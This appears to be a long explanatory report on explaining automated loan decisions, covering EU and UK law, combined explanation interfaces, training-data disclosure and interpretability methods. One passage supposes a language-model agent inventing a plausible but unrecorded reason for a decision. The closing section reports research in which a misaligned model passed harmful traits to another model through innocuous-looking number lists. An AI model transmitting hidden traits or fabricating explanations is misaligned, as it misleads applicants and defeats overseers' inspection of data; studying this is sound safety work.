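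If one of the two missed payments is an error, she now knows that correcting it would have changed the outcome. The bank could also tell her, without the bureau's help, that lowering her utilisation to 60 would have been enough. But the counterfactual doesn't fully explain her score. She wouldn't learn, for instance, that her short history had lowered it more than both missed payments together.

### Who decides what stays secret

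Austria's data protection act generally ruled out access to personal data if access would compromise a business or trade secret. The German data-protection blog datenschutz notizen reports that Dun & Bradstreet relied on this rule, particularly to protect its calculation logic and exact data sources.

The CJEU rejected such a general exclusion. A company that considers the information a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the applicant may see. The same applies if the information contains other people's personal data, as the expert's list of scores might.

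The company therefore can't decide alone what to keep secret. An applicant might still not learn the exact weights, but an authority or a judge can see them and compare them with what the company told her. The rescale rule lacks this check. Someone with access to the bureau's model could tell whether history really accounts for −1.2 or the bureau made up a number that fits the total. The remedy is slow, though, as CK won her first ruling in 2019 and the CJEU gave its answer in February 2025.

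Together, the two judgments allow the applicant to request explanations from both companies where the score plays a determining role. The bureau must then explain the score, and the bank must explain its own decision if that was automated too. If both gave her attributions with the same baseline, she could combine them by hand using the rescale rule. But neither judgment requires the companies to use attributions or coordinate their explanations, so she might receive two explanations that are each intelligible but can't be combined.

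### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, adds a right to explanation that applies even when a decision isn't fully automated. Article 86 covers cases where an organisation uses the output of certain high-risk AI systems to make a decision that significantly affects someone who considers the effect harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can ask the organisation for clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements.

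The high-risk systems include those that assess people's creditworthiness or set their credit scores, but not those that detect financial fraud. In Chen and colleagues' simulated bank, the article would cover the credit score but probably not a genuine fraud score, although both could contribute to the same refusal.

The article would help an applicant whose bank has an employee review each case, since the bank could argue that Article 22 of the GDPR doesn't cover its decision. It is less clear how much the article helps when the bank has bought the score. The duty falls on the organisation that uses the system and makes the decision. A bank might satisfy it by saying that the score was the main reason for the refusal, which would tell the applicant only that the score was low. The article also applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so it supplements the GDPR.

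It is unclear when Article 86 starts to apply to credit scoring. Most of the AI Act was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but amendments that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems, as the National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The new date for credit scoring is 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, so a lawyer could argue that the right has applied since August 2026. A bank could reply that the right covers only high-risk systems, and that no credit-scoring system counts as one until the postponed rules apply. Until a court settles the point, an applicant can rely on Article 86 with confidence only from December 2027.

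## Showing all the stages in one interface

A loan applicant with a legal right to explanations may still have to piece them together herself. Her lender could mail her a feature attribution, publish a model card on its website and keep the preprocessing log on an engineer's computer. Even if all three were accurate, the letter would not direct her to the line in the log that accounts for a particular number. Sokol and Flach suggested combining explanations of data, models and predictions in one interface, and several groups have since built or proposed parts of one.

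### The links between stages

A combined interface has to link:

- the prediction to the features that affected it;
- each feature to its definition, its source and whatever preprocessing did to it;
- the model to its assumptions and test results.

Datasheets and model cards describe the data and the model as a whole, but neither gives the history of a single value, such as one applicant's "missed payments: 2". The lender has to plan for that history early. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), makes this point in its guidance on explaining AI decisions. The ICO's *Summary of the tasks to undertake* tells organisations to collect and preprocess data with explanations in mind, because both steps affect the quality of the explanation they can offer. Under *Task 3*, a lender that uses a phone's location to assess credit risk must also record what the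 location is supposed to indicate about the person.

The links have to lead to the versions in use on the day of the decision. Suppose the lender refuses the applicant in March, when the average income in its data is $32,000, and refits the model in May, when the average is $33,000. Her standardised income in March was −0.58. If the interface converts that back to dollars using May's average and the unchanged standard deviation of $12,000, it will show an income of $26,040 instead of the $25,040 she declared. She might reasonably conclude that the lender had mixed her up with someone else.

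### A screen for the loan applicant

Suppose the lender uses the toy model from the first section, which counts an applicant's missed payments and other loans, not counting the first. The lender refuses anyone who scores above 1.2. The applicant has two missed payments and one other loan, so she scores 2. Here is an invented example of what she might see, in the order she would probably open it.

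| She opens | She sees |
|---|---|
| The decision | We refused your loan. Your risk score was 2, and we refuse above 1.2. Without your other loan you would have scored 1, and we would have approved you. Ask a person to review this. |
| "Why was my score 2?" | Missed payments: +1.5. Other loans: +0.5. We compared you with an applicant who has neither. |
| "Missed payments: 2" | February and March 2020. A missed payment is one that did not arrive by its due date. Source: our own accounts. Known error: until June 2020 our software logged deferrals agreed by phone as missed payments. |
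| "How does the model work?" | It predicts default within 24 months. We fitted it to 32,000 past loans, 84 of them to borrowers under 21. It was right about 93% of test loans. Predicting repayment for everyone would have been right about 92%. |
| "Who built and checked it?" | The team responsible for each step, the manager who approved the model, and the date of the last test. |

She reads the pipeline backwards, starting with the prediction and ending with the people who chose the data. This order suits someone who has just been refused a loan, but it can leave the most important fact until late: the lender may have recorded agreed deferrals as missed payments. If she agreed both deferrals by phone, her true number of missed payments is zero and so is her score. Correcting even one of the two entries would lower her score to 1 and get her the loan. If she stops after the first screen, she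 may pay off a loan when she only needed the lender to correct its records.

The first screen should therefore show the known error next to the advice about the other loan. The lender could automate this with a simple rule that puts a feature's warning on the first screen whenever correcting that feature could change the decision.

### Visual tools and clickable terms

Sokol and Flach cite visual tools that Josua Krause and colleagues described in 2016. One of them, Prospector, plots how a model's predictions respond to a feature, overall and for a single case. A data scientist can also change a patient's values and see how the predicted risk changes. Prospector connects the model with its predictions, but its plots use the model's features, so a user who doesn't understand a feature learns little from its plot.

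Another design adds links to definitions. *From Philosophy to Interfaces* (2021) extends IBM's credit-approval demonstration, in which a bank customer, John, wants to know why a neural network led the bank to refuse him a loan. IBM's version gives him a fixed text, made by filling a template with the result of a contrastive explanation method. The extended version automatically marks terms in that text. When John clicks on one, a box opens with an overview of it, which contains more terms he can click on.

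The design should work with any system that provides textual explanations and rich enough documentation, but good documentation is often missing. If the analyst never wrote down how she grouped the occupations, clicking on `occ_grp_7` won't bring up an explanation. General documentation also can't explain why the bank's records show two missed payments for John. To explain that, the interface needs a record of what happened to his data.

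### Sentences generated from provenance

A loan demonstrator from the University of Southampton and King's College London generates explanations from such records. Open Provenance, which hosts it, gives an example for an organisation that wants to check its own system. The organisation can read that a data engineer, staff/259, assessed the pipeline and that its accuracy is 79.58%. It can also read that the same engineer selected the file `loans_filtered.xz`, split the training file and fitted the pipeline, and that a manager, staff/37, approved it. Under each explanation, the user can ask why the organisation needs it.

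Developers have to decide what to record before the system makes any decisions. *A Methodology and Software Architecture to Support Explainability-by-Design* (2022) describes a method in which they first specify the explanations they want. A data engineer then finds the items in the application's data flows that contain the minimum information for all those explanations. The application records these items as it runs, so that someone can trace a decision back to its input data and to whoever was responsible for each activity. The explanation software retrieves what it needs from this record.

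In the demonstrator's example, an auditor could notice that the engineer who fitted the pipeline also assessed it, which may call for an independent test. She could also ask which loans the lender removed to produce `loans_filtered.xz`, because the file name doesn't specify them. The 79.58% accuracy figure needs context too, since it would be unimpressive if borrowers had repaid 80% of the test loans.

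An applicant would get much less from the same sentences. She doesn't know staff/259, and she can't tell from a list of files whether her own record is correct. Even for the auditor, a log of actions leaves out the reasons for them unless someone enters those too. For example, the sentence about the manager records the approval but not why he or she gave it.

### A question bank and a language-model agent

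The broadest of these designs is Holistic Explainable AI (HXAI), which Paterakis and colleagues proposed in 2025. Five of its six components are the explanations listed in the first section, from the data to the model's quality. The sixth is the communication channel, through which the explanations reach the user.

Paterakis and colleagues divide users into data scientists, data analysts and domain experts, such as doctors or road-safety managers. They collect 112 questions that these users may ask, compared with 20 in an earlier survey by Ali and colleagues. The larger bank reflects a problem they see when engineers hand a system over to its users. The engineers may deliver a ranked list of influential features and think they have explained the model, but the decision makers want to know why one feature matters more than another, whether a realistic intervention would change the prediction,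 and whether they can trust the data sources under all operating conditions.

Paterakis and colleagues surveyed current software against these needs and found critical gaps, much like those in the research literature. A lender that installs a popular explanation package therefore can't assume it will fill all five rows of the applicant's screen.

To bring the components together, they propose an agent based on a large language model, a program that generates text. The agent would use other software to look up stored information and run calculations, then rewrite the technical results for each kind of user. This is appealing because, instead of searching through 112 questions, the applicant could ask, "I left my income blank. What did you put there?"

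The evidence for the agent is indirect. Paterakis and colleagues base their framework on theories of how people explain things, principles of interface design and other researchers' user studies. The contributions they list include the proposal to use agents, but not a test of whether an agent helps users understand more. They acknowledge that language models have limited access to knowledge outside their training data, which is why the agent needs other software.

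Access to records won't help if the records are incomplete. Suppose the applicant asks why the lender used the median income, and nobody wrote down the reason. The agent could produce a plausible one, such as "the median is less sensitive to very high incomes". That is true of medians, but it may not be why the analyst chose it. A safer agent would cite the record behind each statement and reply "there is no record of the reason" when it found none. A useful test would be to remove some records, then count how often the agent invented an answer and how often applicants noticed.

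### Combined explanations for health-care experts

In *EXMOS*, Bhattacharya, Stumpf and colleagues (2024) provide the most direct evidence on combining explanations. They gave each health-care expert one of three dashboards and tested whether the experts could improve a diabetes prediction model by changing its training data.

| Version | What it showed |
|---|---|
| Data-centric | The main findings about the training data, such as the share of extreme values; the distribution of each feature; a rating of data quality |
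| Model-centric | The most important features overall, based on SHAP; the main rules for predicting who has diabetes |
| Combined | Everything in the other two |

Every version also showed the model's accuracy, the number of training examples, the features in use, and the change since the previous version of the model.

Participants could change the data by hand, for instance by dropping blood pressure as a feature or excluding patients over 80. They could also have the software list possible faults in the data and correct the ones they selected. The software then refitted the model and updated the dashboard so they could see the effect of their changes.

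Seventy health-care experts took part in a quantitative study and thirty in a qualitative one, and each person used only one version. Participants with the combined dashboard improved the model significantly more than the others. They also reported a higher workload, but this did not reduce their understanding of the system or their trust in it. Explanations of the model alone gave people too little guidance on what to change in the data, while explanations of the data helped them understand what had happened after a change.

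*Lessons Learned from EXMOS User Studies* (Bhattacharya, Stumpf and colleagues, 2023), a technical report on the same two studies, gives more detail. The data-centric group slightly outperformed the model-centric group, which spent more time on average but struggled to improve the model by hand. People with the combined version spent longer looking at the explanations but then configured the data faster and more effectively. According to the report's abstract, the combined version was also the most effective for trust and understanding. The introductions to both documents say only that the heavier workload did not harm either, which is the safer reading.

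The result makes sense for this task, because someone repairing training data needs to see both which features the model relies on and what is wrong with them. A loan applicant can't refit the lender's model, so she may gain less from seeing both. The participants were also specialists in the subject of the data, while most borrowers know much less about credit scoring than a nurse knows about diabetes.

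Accuracy can also be a misleading measure of improvement. Suppose a model is right about 90% of 900 younger patients and 60% of 100 patients over 80, which makes 87% overall. If someone excludes the older patients from both the training data and the test data, accuracy rises to 90% even though no prediction has improved. An interface that lets people edit the data should therefore keep the test cases fixed, or at least show how many test cases each change removes.

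### Too much information, and numbers that disagree

Sokol and Flach warned that many partial explanations could overwhelm a reader, and the EXMOS participants did find the combined dashboard more work. Bhattacharya and colleagues recommend showing a summary first and keeping most of the detail for later screens. In *Task 6*, the ICO similarly advises organisations to put the most relevant explanations in a first layer and the rest behind tabs, links or expanding sections.

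The evidence that layers reduce effort is weak. The ICO bases its advice on its other guidance and on discussions with industry. In Anik and Bunt's 2026 study of training-data explanations, hiding the details until the reader asked for them did not reliably make the task less demanding. Layers may still help people find what they need, but the lender should test that with applicants.

A summary can also hide important details. The EXMOS dashboard rates data quality scores above 80 as good, from 50 to 80 as moderate, and below 50 as poor. Bhattacharya and colleagues name six possible checks, including outliers, class imbalance and redundant data, and suggest that each can have equal weight. If the score is a simple average, a file that completely fails one check and passes the other five gets 83, so the first screen would show its quality as good.

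Contradictions can appear even when every explanation is correct. The toy model gives three different numbers for the effect of the applicant's other loan:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| How much of your score comes from the loan, compared with an applicant who has no loans or missed payments? (Shapley value) | 0.5 |
| How much would your score fall if you paid it off? (counterfactual) | 1 |
| How much does a first loan add on average, for the three borrowers in the earlier example? (partial dependence) | 0.67 |

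If the interface labels all three numbers "effect of other loans", it will look broken, and she may use the wrong one. If she subtracts the Shapley value of 0.5 from her score of 2, she gets 1.5, which is still above the cut-off, so she would wrongly conclude that paying off the loan was pointless. Lenders could easily create this problem by following good advice, since the ICO's checklist for opaque models includes counterfactuals as well as feature importance, both overall and for single cases. The remedy is to label each number with the question it answers and put only the counterfactual on the first screen.

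Some disagreements reflect a real difference between stages, and the interface should show them. The lender's datasheet lists 400 borrowers under 21, but according to the preprocessing log, only 84 of them reached the model. A designer who wanted a tidy screen, or a language-model agent asked for a coherent story, might show only one of these figures. The reader would then have no reason to ask what happened to the other 316 borrowers.

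### Choosing explanations by audience

The usual reply to the problem of overload is that nobody needs to see everything. The ICO's *What goes into an explanation?* divides explanations into six types and notes that an organisation may not need to give all of them to the person affected. Each type can cover the process behind the system, the outcome of a particular decision, or both. For the loan, the types might look like this:

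| Type | Process | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rationale | Why the lender chose this kind of model | What raised the applicant's score |
| Responsibility | Who is accountable for each step | Whom to ask for a review, and how long it takes |
| Data | Where the training data came from, and how the lender cleaned them | Which of her own data the lender used, and their source |
| Fairness | How the lender looked for bias | How it treated similar applicants |
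| Safety and performance | How the lender tested the model | Whether the system worked properly in her case |
| Impact | How the lender assessed the effects on borrowers | What the decision could mean for her |

Strictly speaking, responsibility is entirely a matter of process, but the ICO also includes the steps a person can take after a decision. The fairness row includes whether the target is reasonable and whether biases in society affected how the organisation turned its aims into something measurable. Considering those questions could have led the hospital in Obermeyer and colleagues' study to ask whether medical costs were a fair measure of need.

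The types also help an organisation decide when to give each explanation. According to the ICO, it can give the process explanations before it makes a decision, along with some facts about the outcome, such as who will be responsible for it. The applicant then has less to read on the day she is refused. The ICO also wants her to be able to discuss the decision with a competent person, and an interface can't replace that discussion.

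Bell, Nov and Stoyanovich (2022), in *Think About the Stakeholders First!*, offer a simpler scheme. Their grid has three columns for what an explanation covers (the data, the algorithm or the outcome) and two rows for its scope (one person or the whole system). They fill it with laws, which show that regulators already ask for different cells. The GDPR's right to a copy of one's personal data concerns the data of one person, for example, and New York City's bias audits of hiring software concern the outcomes of a whole system. The lender could fill the same grid as follows:

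| | Data | Algorithm | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | Her own records, with their sources | Each feature's share in her score | What would have changed the decision; how to appeal |
| Whole system | The datasheet and preprocessing log | The model card and overall feature importance | Refusal and error rates for different groups |

Bell and colleagues say that policymakers and compliance officers mostly need the bottom row, while the people affected and the staff who use the system to make decisions mostly need the top row. Auditors may need both. This division is a sensible starting point for ordering the screens but a bad way to restrict access, because the note about phone deferrals, the most useful thing the applicant could read, comes from the datasheet in the bottom row. The grid also puts preprocessing in the same column as the data, so a designer could fill that cell with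 statistics about the original file and forget to mention the step that removed most of the young borrowers.

Bell and colleagues describe a case that suggests choosing the right audience is not enough. Portugal's national employment agency uses a system that predicts whether an unemployed person is at low, medium or high risk of remaining out of work for a year or more. Job counsellors saw the SHAP values that had most influenced each person's score, as the grid would suggest. Researchers found that the explanations made the counsellors more confident but had a somewhat negative effect on the quality of their decisions, which a satisfaction survey could have missed.

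The designers considered the needs of developers, policymakers and counsellors, but they also overlooked those of the unemployed people themselves. Someone rated as low risk might want to appeal, because a higher rating could lead to more help.

In Britain, organisations still have a good deal of freedom over whom to serve and what to show. The ICO wrote its guidance with the Alan Turing Institute, a research institute for data science and AI, and published it in May 2020 (Hackston, 2021, *Reflecting on the first year of the ‘Explaining decisions made with AI’*). ICO and The Alan Turing Institute's *Part 2* describes it as good practice, not a statutory code, though the duties in data protection law still apply. The guidance is under review because of a data law that received Royal Assent in June 2025, according to a notice on ICO and The Alan Turing Institute's *Explaining decisions made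 with AI*. The regulator, now the Information Commission, must also write a statutory code on AI and automated decisions. According to Mondaq's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*, the code will probably take effect no earlier than 2027, and courts will have to take it into account.

If a lender builds separate views for applicants and auditors, it should connect them. A reference number on the applicant's screen could open the full record of the same decision for an auditor or regulator. The applicant wouldn't have to understand the preprocessing log, or even be allowed to see all of it, to get someone to check whether her two missed payments were phone deferrals.

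## Language models: undisclosed data, tokens and learned features

A lender can link its screens to its records only if it has the records. Suppose it pays for access to a large language model and uses it to determine, from the notes that staff type after phone calls, whether a borrower agreed a deferral. For the applicant's call in February 2020, the model returns "no deferral", and her missed payment stays on file. The note is in ordinary English, so she doesn't have to decode a column like `occ_grp_7`. But the lender didn't collect the text used to train the model and has probably never seen any of it.

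### The pipeline behind a generated answer

| Stage | What happens | Nearest equivalent in the loan pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | The developer gathers web pages, books, code, licensed text, users' conversations and text that other models wrote | Gathering the loan records |
| Filtering | Software drops duplicates and unwanted material, and the developer decides how much of each source to use | Dropping and joining rows |
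| Tokenisation | A tokeniser splits the text into words or pieces of words, called tokens, and gives each a number | Encoding occupations as columns |
| Pretraining | The model learns to predict the next token | Fitting the model |
| Later training | The developer trains the model further on sample answers, and on ratings or automatic checks of its own answers | Refitting the model to a new target |
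| Run time | The model receives standing instructions (the system prompt), any documents that software has looked up, and the user's request | The applicant's form |

Tokens are easier for readers than encoded columns because software can display the original text. A tokeniser might split "deferral" into "defer" and "ral", and an attribution would then give one word two shares. Adding up the shares has the same fault as it does for one-hot columns, so the software should treat the word as a single player.

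The run-time text is the easiest stage for the lender to explain, because the lender wrote most of it. If the system prompt includes "when the note is unclear, answer no deferral", that line may explain the applicant's result better than anything in the training data. For the other stages, the applicant and the lender both depend on what the developer discloses.

### What developers disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 items of information about their flagship models, with one point for each item. The average score was about 41, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

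| Part of the pipeline | Result | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| How the company acquired its data | 31% of points on average | Only IBM disclosed its sources of licensed data |
| What the data contain, and whether outsiders can examine or reproduce them | 15% on average | Eight companies scored nothing |
| The stages of training and the aim of each | About half of the companies disclosed them | Fewer than in earlier editions |
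| How the model should behave, including its default system prompt | 67% on average | Mistral scored nothing |

None of the 100 items is specifically about tokenisation.

The drop from 58 overstates the decline, because Wan and colleagues kept only nine items unchanged from the previous edition and made several others stricter. They also had to search for information on six companies that submitted no report. Some companies did disclose less, though. AI21 Labs published how much energy and computing power it used to build its model in 2024, but not in 2025.

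AI21 Labs scored 92% for disclosing how it acquired its data but zero for disclosing what the data contain, so readers can learn where the text came from but not how much there is or which languages it includes.

Wan and colleagues note that copyright lawsuits give developers a reason to say little about their data. Disclosure is still possible, since IBM earned every point for its data. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlap with the tests it reports, so outsiders can't tell how much of a high score comes from questions that were in the training data.

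Downloadable models are not much better documented. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the training-data information required by the Open Source Initiative's definition. A developer can publish a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) without publishing the text it was trained on. Exceptions include a Swiss public consortium that released its weights, data and training code.

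The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. They fill in a European Commission template, naming the large public datasets they used and the top tenth of the web domains they crawled, by volume of content. They need only describe licensed data, user data and synthetic (model-generated) data in broader terms. The duty began in August 2025, but developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market.

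Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) report in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* that by March 2026 there were still no training data summaries from the leading developers to assess. They graded five summaries from other projects. Four passed, including the one for the Swiss model Apertus, which received top marks throughout, but Microsoft's summary for its Phi model failed. Small teams can evidently produce these summaries, although a team that has already published its data has much less to lose by summarising it.

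The Commission could not enforce the duty until August 2026. Wright (2026) reports in *AI Round-Up* that the Commission used its new powers on 24 August to send formal requests to leading laboratories, but they concerned security practices.

California's AB 2013 also requires a general description of training datasets. xAI sued to block its enforcement, lost in the trial court and appealed, according to *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?*, an opinion piece supporting the law (Whitmer and Rashkovich, 2026). An illustrator who wants to know whether a model was trained on her drawings might learn from such a summary the name of a dataset and when the data were collected. Popular AI (2026) points out in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* that the law does not expressly require a searchable list of works. Like a datasheet, the summary can't link any part of the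 data to a particular answer.

### Matching an answer to the training text

Outsiders can do more when they have the data themselves. They can count how often a claim appears, look for test questions, or retrain a small model without some of the documents. They can also find material that the developer missed. Whitmer and Rashkovich recall that researchers discovered child sexual abuse material in a widely used image dataset, which was possible only because they could inspect it.

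The research institute Ai2 publishes the training data for its OLMo language models. In *OLMoTrace* (2025), Liu, Blanton and colleagues describe a tool that searches those data for passages matching a model's answer. For the largest model they covered, the data came to about 4.6 trillion tokens in 3.2 billion documents. The tool works in four steps:

1. It finds every stretch of the answer that occurs word for word in the training data. A stretch has to consist of whole words, can't run on past the end of a sentence, and can't be part of a longer match.
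2. It multiplies together the frequencies of the tokens in each stretch and keeps the stretches with the lowest products, about one for every 20 tokens in the answer.
3. It retrieves up to ten documents for each stretch it has kept.
4. It merges overlapping stretches and ranks the documents by how closely their wording resembles the whole exchange.

The second step removes uninformative matches. If each of the five tokens in "at the end of the" accounts for one in 50 of all tokens, multiplying their frequencies gives 1 in 312.5 million. Three tokens that each account for one in 100,000 give 1 in a quadrillion. The tool would keep the three rare tokens, which have the lower product, and drop the five common ones.

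The search takes seconds because the tool uses an index of every position in the training data, sorted alphabetically by the text that follows each position. The software checks the middle of the index, discards the half that can't contain the phrase, and repeats. About 42 halvings are enough to search 4.6 trillion positions.

Suppose a borrower asks an OLMo model about late payments, and it answers that a default stays on a British credit file for six years. OLMoTrace might highlight that sentence and show a forum post from the training data that contains it. The borrower can then check who wrote the post and when, but she can't conclude that the post caused the answer. Thousands of other pages may state the same rule in other words, and the tool would miss them because it finds only exact matches. The model would probably have given the same answer if it had been trained without the post.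 Liu and colleagues warn against reading the retrieved documents as causes of the answer, or as evidence that it is true.

### Estimating which examples mattered

Training data attribution tries to estimate causes. Nguyen, Bertram and colleagues (2024), in *Towards User-Focused Research in Training Data Attribution for Human-Centered Explainable AI*, give the usual definition. The score of a training example $z$ for a test case is the change in the model's error on that case when the developer leaves $z$ out of training:

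$$\tau(z) = \mathcal{L}(\text{model trained without } z) - \mathcal{L}(\text{model trained with } z)$$

If the model gives the correct answer a probability of 30%, its error, measured by the negative natural logarithm of that probability, is 1.204. If the probability without $z$ is 25%, the error without $z$ is 1.386. The score is the difference, 0.18, which is positive because $z$ improved the prediction.

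Nobody can retrain a large language model once for every document, so researchers approximate the score. Most methods use gradients, which give the direction training on a text would move the model's weights. A document gets a high score if training on it would move the weights in a similar direction to training on the answer.

In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) applied a method of this kind to a model with 8 billion weights and searched its entire training set of over 160 billion tokens. For each document that a method retrieved for a factual statement, they checked whether the document stated the fact and whether one more training step on it made the model more likely to produce the fact.

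A keyword search was better at finding documents that stated the fact, while the gradient method was better at finding documents that affected the model. Some of the influential documents only reinforced general patterns, such as which names are common. The two methods can therefore return different documents for the same answer even when both work correctly, though their results grew more alike with larger models and more training. The influence test is an approximation, because adding a step at the end of training is not the same as leaving a document out from the beginning.

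The definition also has a weakness that better approximations can't remove. Suppose two pages contain the same fact and either would be enough for the model to learn it. Leaving out one page changes nothing, so each gets a score of zero, even though the model would not have learned the fact if both were left out. Scoring groups of examples avoids this.

Developers also seem to want attribution to groups of training examples. For *Exploring Practitioner Perspectives On Training Data Attribution Explanations*, Nguyen, Kortukov and colleagues (2023) interviewed ten people who use or build machine-learning systems in fields such as health care and human resources. None used training data attribution or knew about it. A doctor was curious about the training data but called looking at it a time-consuming luxury. The developers were more interested because most of their work was on data, though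 one doubted that he could learn much from a single example in a large dataset.

In the 2024 study's follow-up survey, 31 developers adjusted an imaginary debugging tool for a bird classifier and a credit-scoring app. They could display one to ten training examples for each error.

| Setting | What the developers chose, over both tasks |
|---|---|
| Number of examples | Ten: 64%. One or two: nobody |
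| Change to the data that defines influence | More weight: 39%. Removal: 38%. A different label: 23% |
| Measure of the effect | Error: 48%. Probability of the true class: 26%. Probability of the predicted class: 26% |

Ten was the maximum, so many of them might have chosen more. They had no statistically significant preference on the other two settings. Their comments suggest this was because each developer chose the change that suited their own guess about what had gone wrong. They also wanted scores reliable enough to act on, and some worried that a change to fix one error would alter the model's behaviour elsewhere.

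Many comments were about data that the training set lacked, such as more varied pictures of a bird. Searching the training documents cannot find data that is missing from them. If a language model misreads "payment holiday" in the lender's notes, its training data may have had too few British phone notes, and the highest-scoring documents would not show that.

Nguyen and colleagues recruited the participants, who worked with images and tables, through their own contacts and social media. Developers of language models may have other priorities, but the argument for groups is probably stronger when one document is a tiny part of trillions of tokens.

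### Features that nobody named

Some researchers look for explanations inside the model instead. While a language model processes a token, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A single number in the list usually responds to many unrelated things, so researchers use a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites the list as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at a time. For an activation list $x$, a common version computes

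$$h = \max(0,\; W_e x + b_e) \qquad \hat{x} = W_d h + b_d$$

where $h$ contains the strengths of the features and $\hat{x}$ is the reconstructed list. The researchers choose the $W$'s and $b$'s to minimise

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i h_i$$

The first term penalises lost information and the second penalises active features. Whatever remains in $x - \hat{x}$ is activity that no feature describes.

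The learned features have numbers but no names. A person, or more often another language model, reads the passages in which a feature is most active and writes a label such as "late payments". Naming is harder here than with tabular data, where the lender could have kept a key to `occ_grp_7`. No key ever existed for a learned feature, so its label is always a guess from examples.

Suppose a feature is active in 100 of 1,000 passages. Sixty of them concern late payments and the other 40 concern late trains and late homework, so the label "late payments" is wrong for 40% of the passages in which the feature is active. If the lender's engineer finds that the "late payments" feature pushed the model towards "no deferral", this explanation is readable but may be false, because the note might say that the borrower's train was late and she would ring back.

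Researchers can test a feature's label by checking whether someone who has only the label can predict where the feature will be active. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied this test to untrained language models with random weights, and the labels scored about as well as those for trained models. A random network still passes on patterns from its input text, and a labeller can name them. A good score therefore shows that a label fits the text, but not that the model learned the feature or uses it.

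The set of features also depends on chance. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders with 131,000 features on the same part of Llama 3 8B, using different random starting values, and found that they shared only about 30% of their features. Two engineers using different autoencoders could therefore explain the same answer in largely different terms, much as equally accurate credit models can give different reasons for a refusal.

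Even well-labelled features leave much of a model's behaviour unexplained. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic replaced part of a language model with features from a related method. The substitute predicted the same next token as the original in about half the cases. In a companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) report that tracing features gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Both figures date from early 2025, and the second is the researchers' own judgement. Even so, they are grounds for not presenting a list of active features to an applicant as the reason for her result.

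### A trait passed on through lists of numbers

All of these methods would be less necessary if people could understand a model by reading its training data. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) tested a case where they could read all of the training data, but reading it didn't help them understand the model.

The researchers used a system prompt to tell one copy of GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, that it loved owls. This copy, the teacher, then continued lists of random-looking numbers. Software discarded any output that contained anything except numbers in the required format. The researchers fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on 10,000 of these lists, then asked it for its favourite animal in many wordings. It answered "owl" over 60% of the time, compared with 12% before the training. Numbers from a teacher without the owl prompt had no such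 effect.

A more worrying version used a teacher that had learned harmful behaviour from examples of insecure code. The researchers filtered its lists again and removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666. When they asked the student ordinary open questions, nearly 10% of its answers were harmful, and some recommended violence. The original model gave no harmful answers, and students of harmless teachers gave them under 1% of the time.

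The effect vanished when the teacher and the student came from different base models. Number lists from a GPT-4.1 nano teacher, for example, had no effect on a student built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5. The effect also vanished when the researchers put the lists in the student's prompt instead of training on them. They therefore think the pattern in the lists affects only a model that starts from the same weights, and is not a hidden message about owls that any reader could decode.

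A toy model helps explain this. Suppose one internal weight, $w$, affects two outputs: a number score of $2w$ and an owl score of $3w$. The teacher and student both start with $w = 1$.

| Model | $w$ | Number score | Owl score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student before training | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Teacher with a stronger preference for owls | 1.1 | 2.2 | 3.3 |
| Student after copying the teacher's number score | 1.1 | 2.2 | 3.3 |

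The student copied only the number score, but doing so required raising $w$, which also raised its owl score. If another model's owl score were $-3w$, copying the same numbers would lower it from −3.0 to −3.3.

Cloud and colleagues prove that if the teacher and student start from the same weights, one sufficiently small training step on the teacher's outputs can't move the student away from the teacher, whatever the inputs are. Real fine-tuning takes many steps, and their filters discarded some of the outputs, so the proof supports the experimental results but doesn't fully explain them.

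The effect seems to be fragile. Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, traced it mainly to a small number of tokens where teachers with different preferences would have chosen differently. Ignoring those tokens in training removed most of the effect, and paraphrasing the prompts usually suppressed it. The experiments are also artificial, since students were trained only on one teacher's output. They don't show how often traits spread this way in commercial models, which learn from a mixture of sources.

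They do show that an inspector could read every row of a dataset, find nothing wrong and still miss how the data will affect a model. The inspector would learn more by asking which model wrote the rows and whether the student model started from the same weights as that model. Developers can answer these questions about provenance without publishing any text. Wan and colleagues found that seven of the 13 companies in the 2025 index disclosed which other models their flagship model was derived from.
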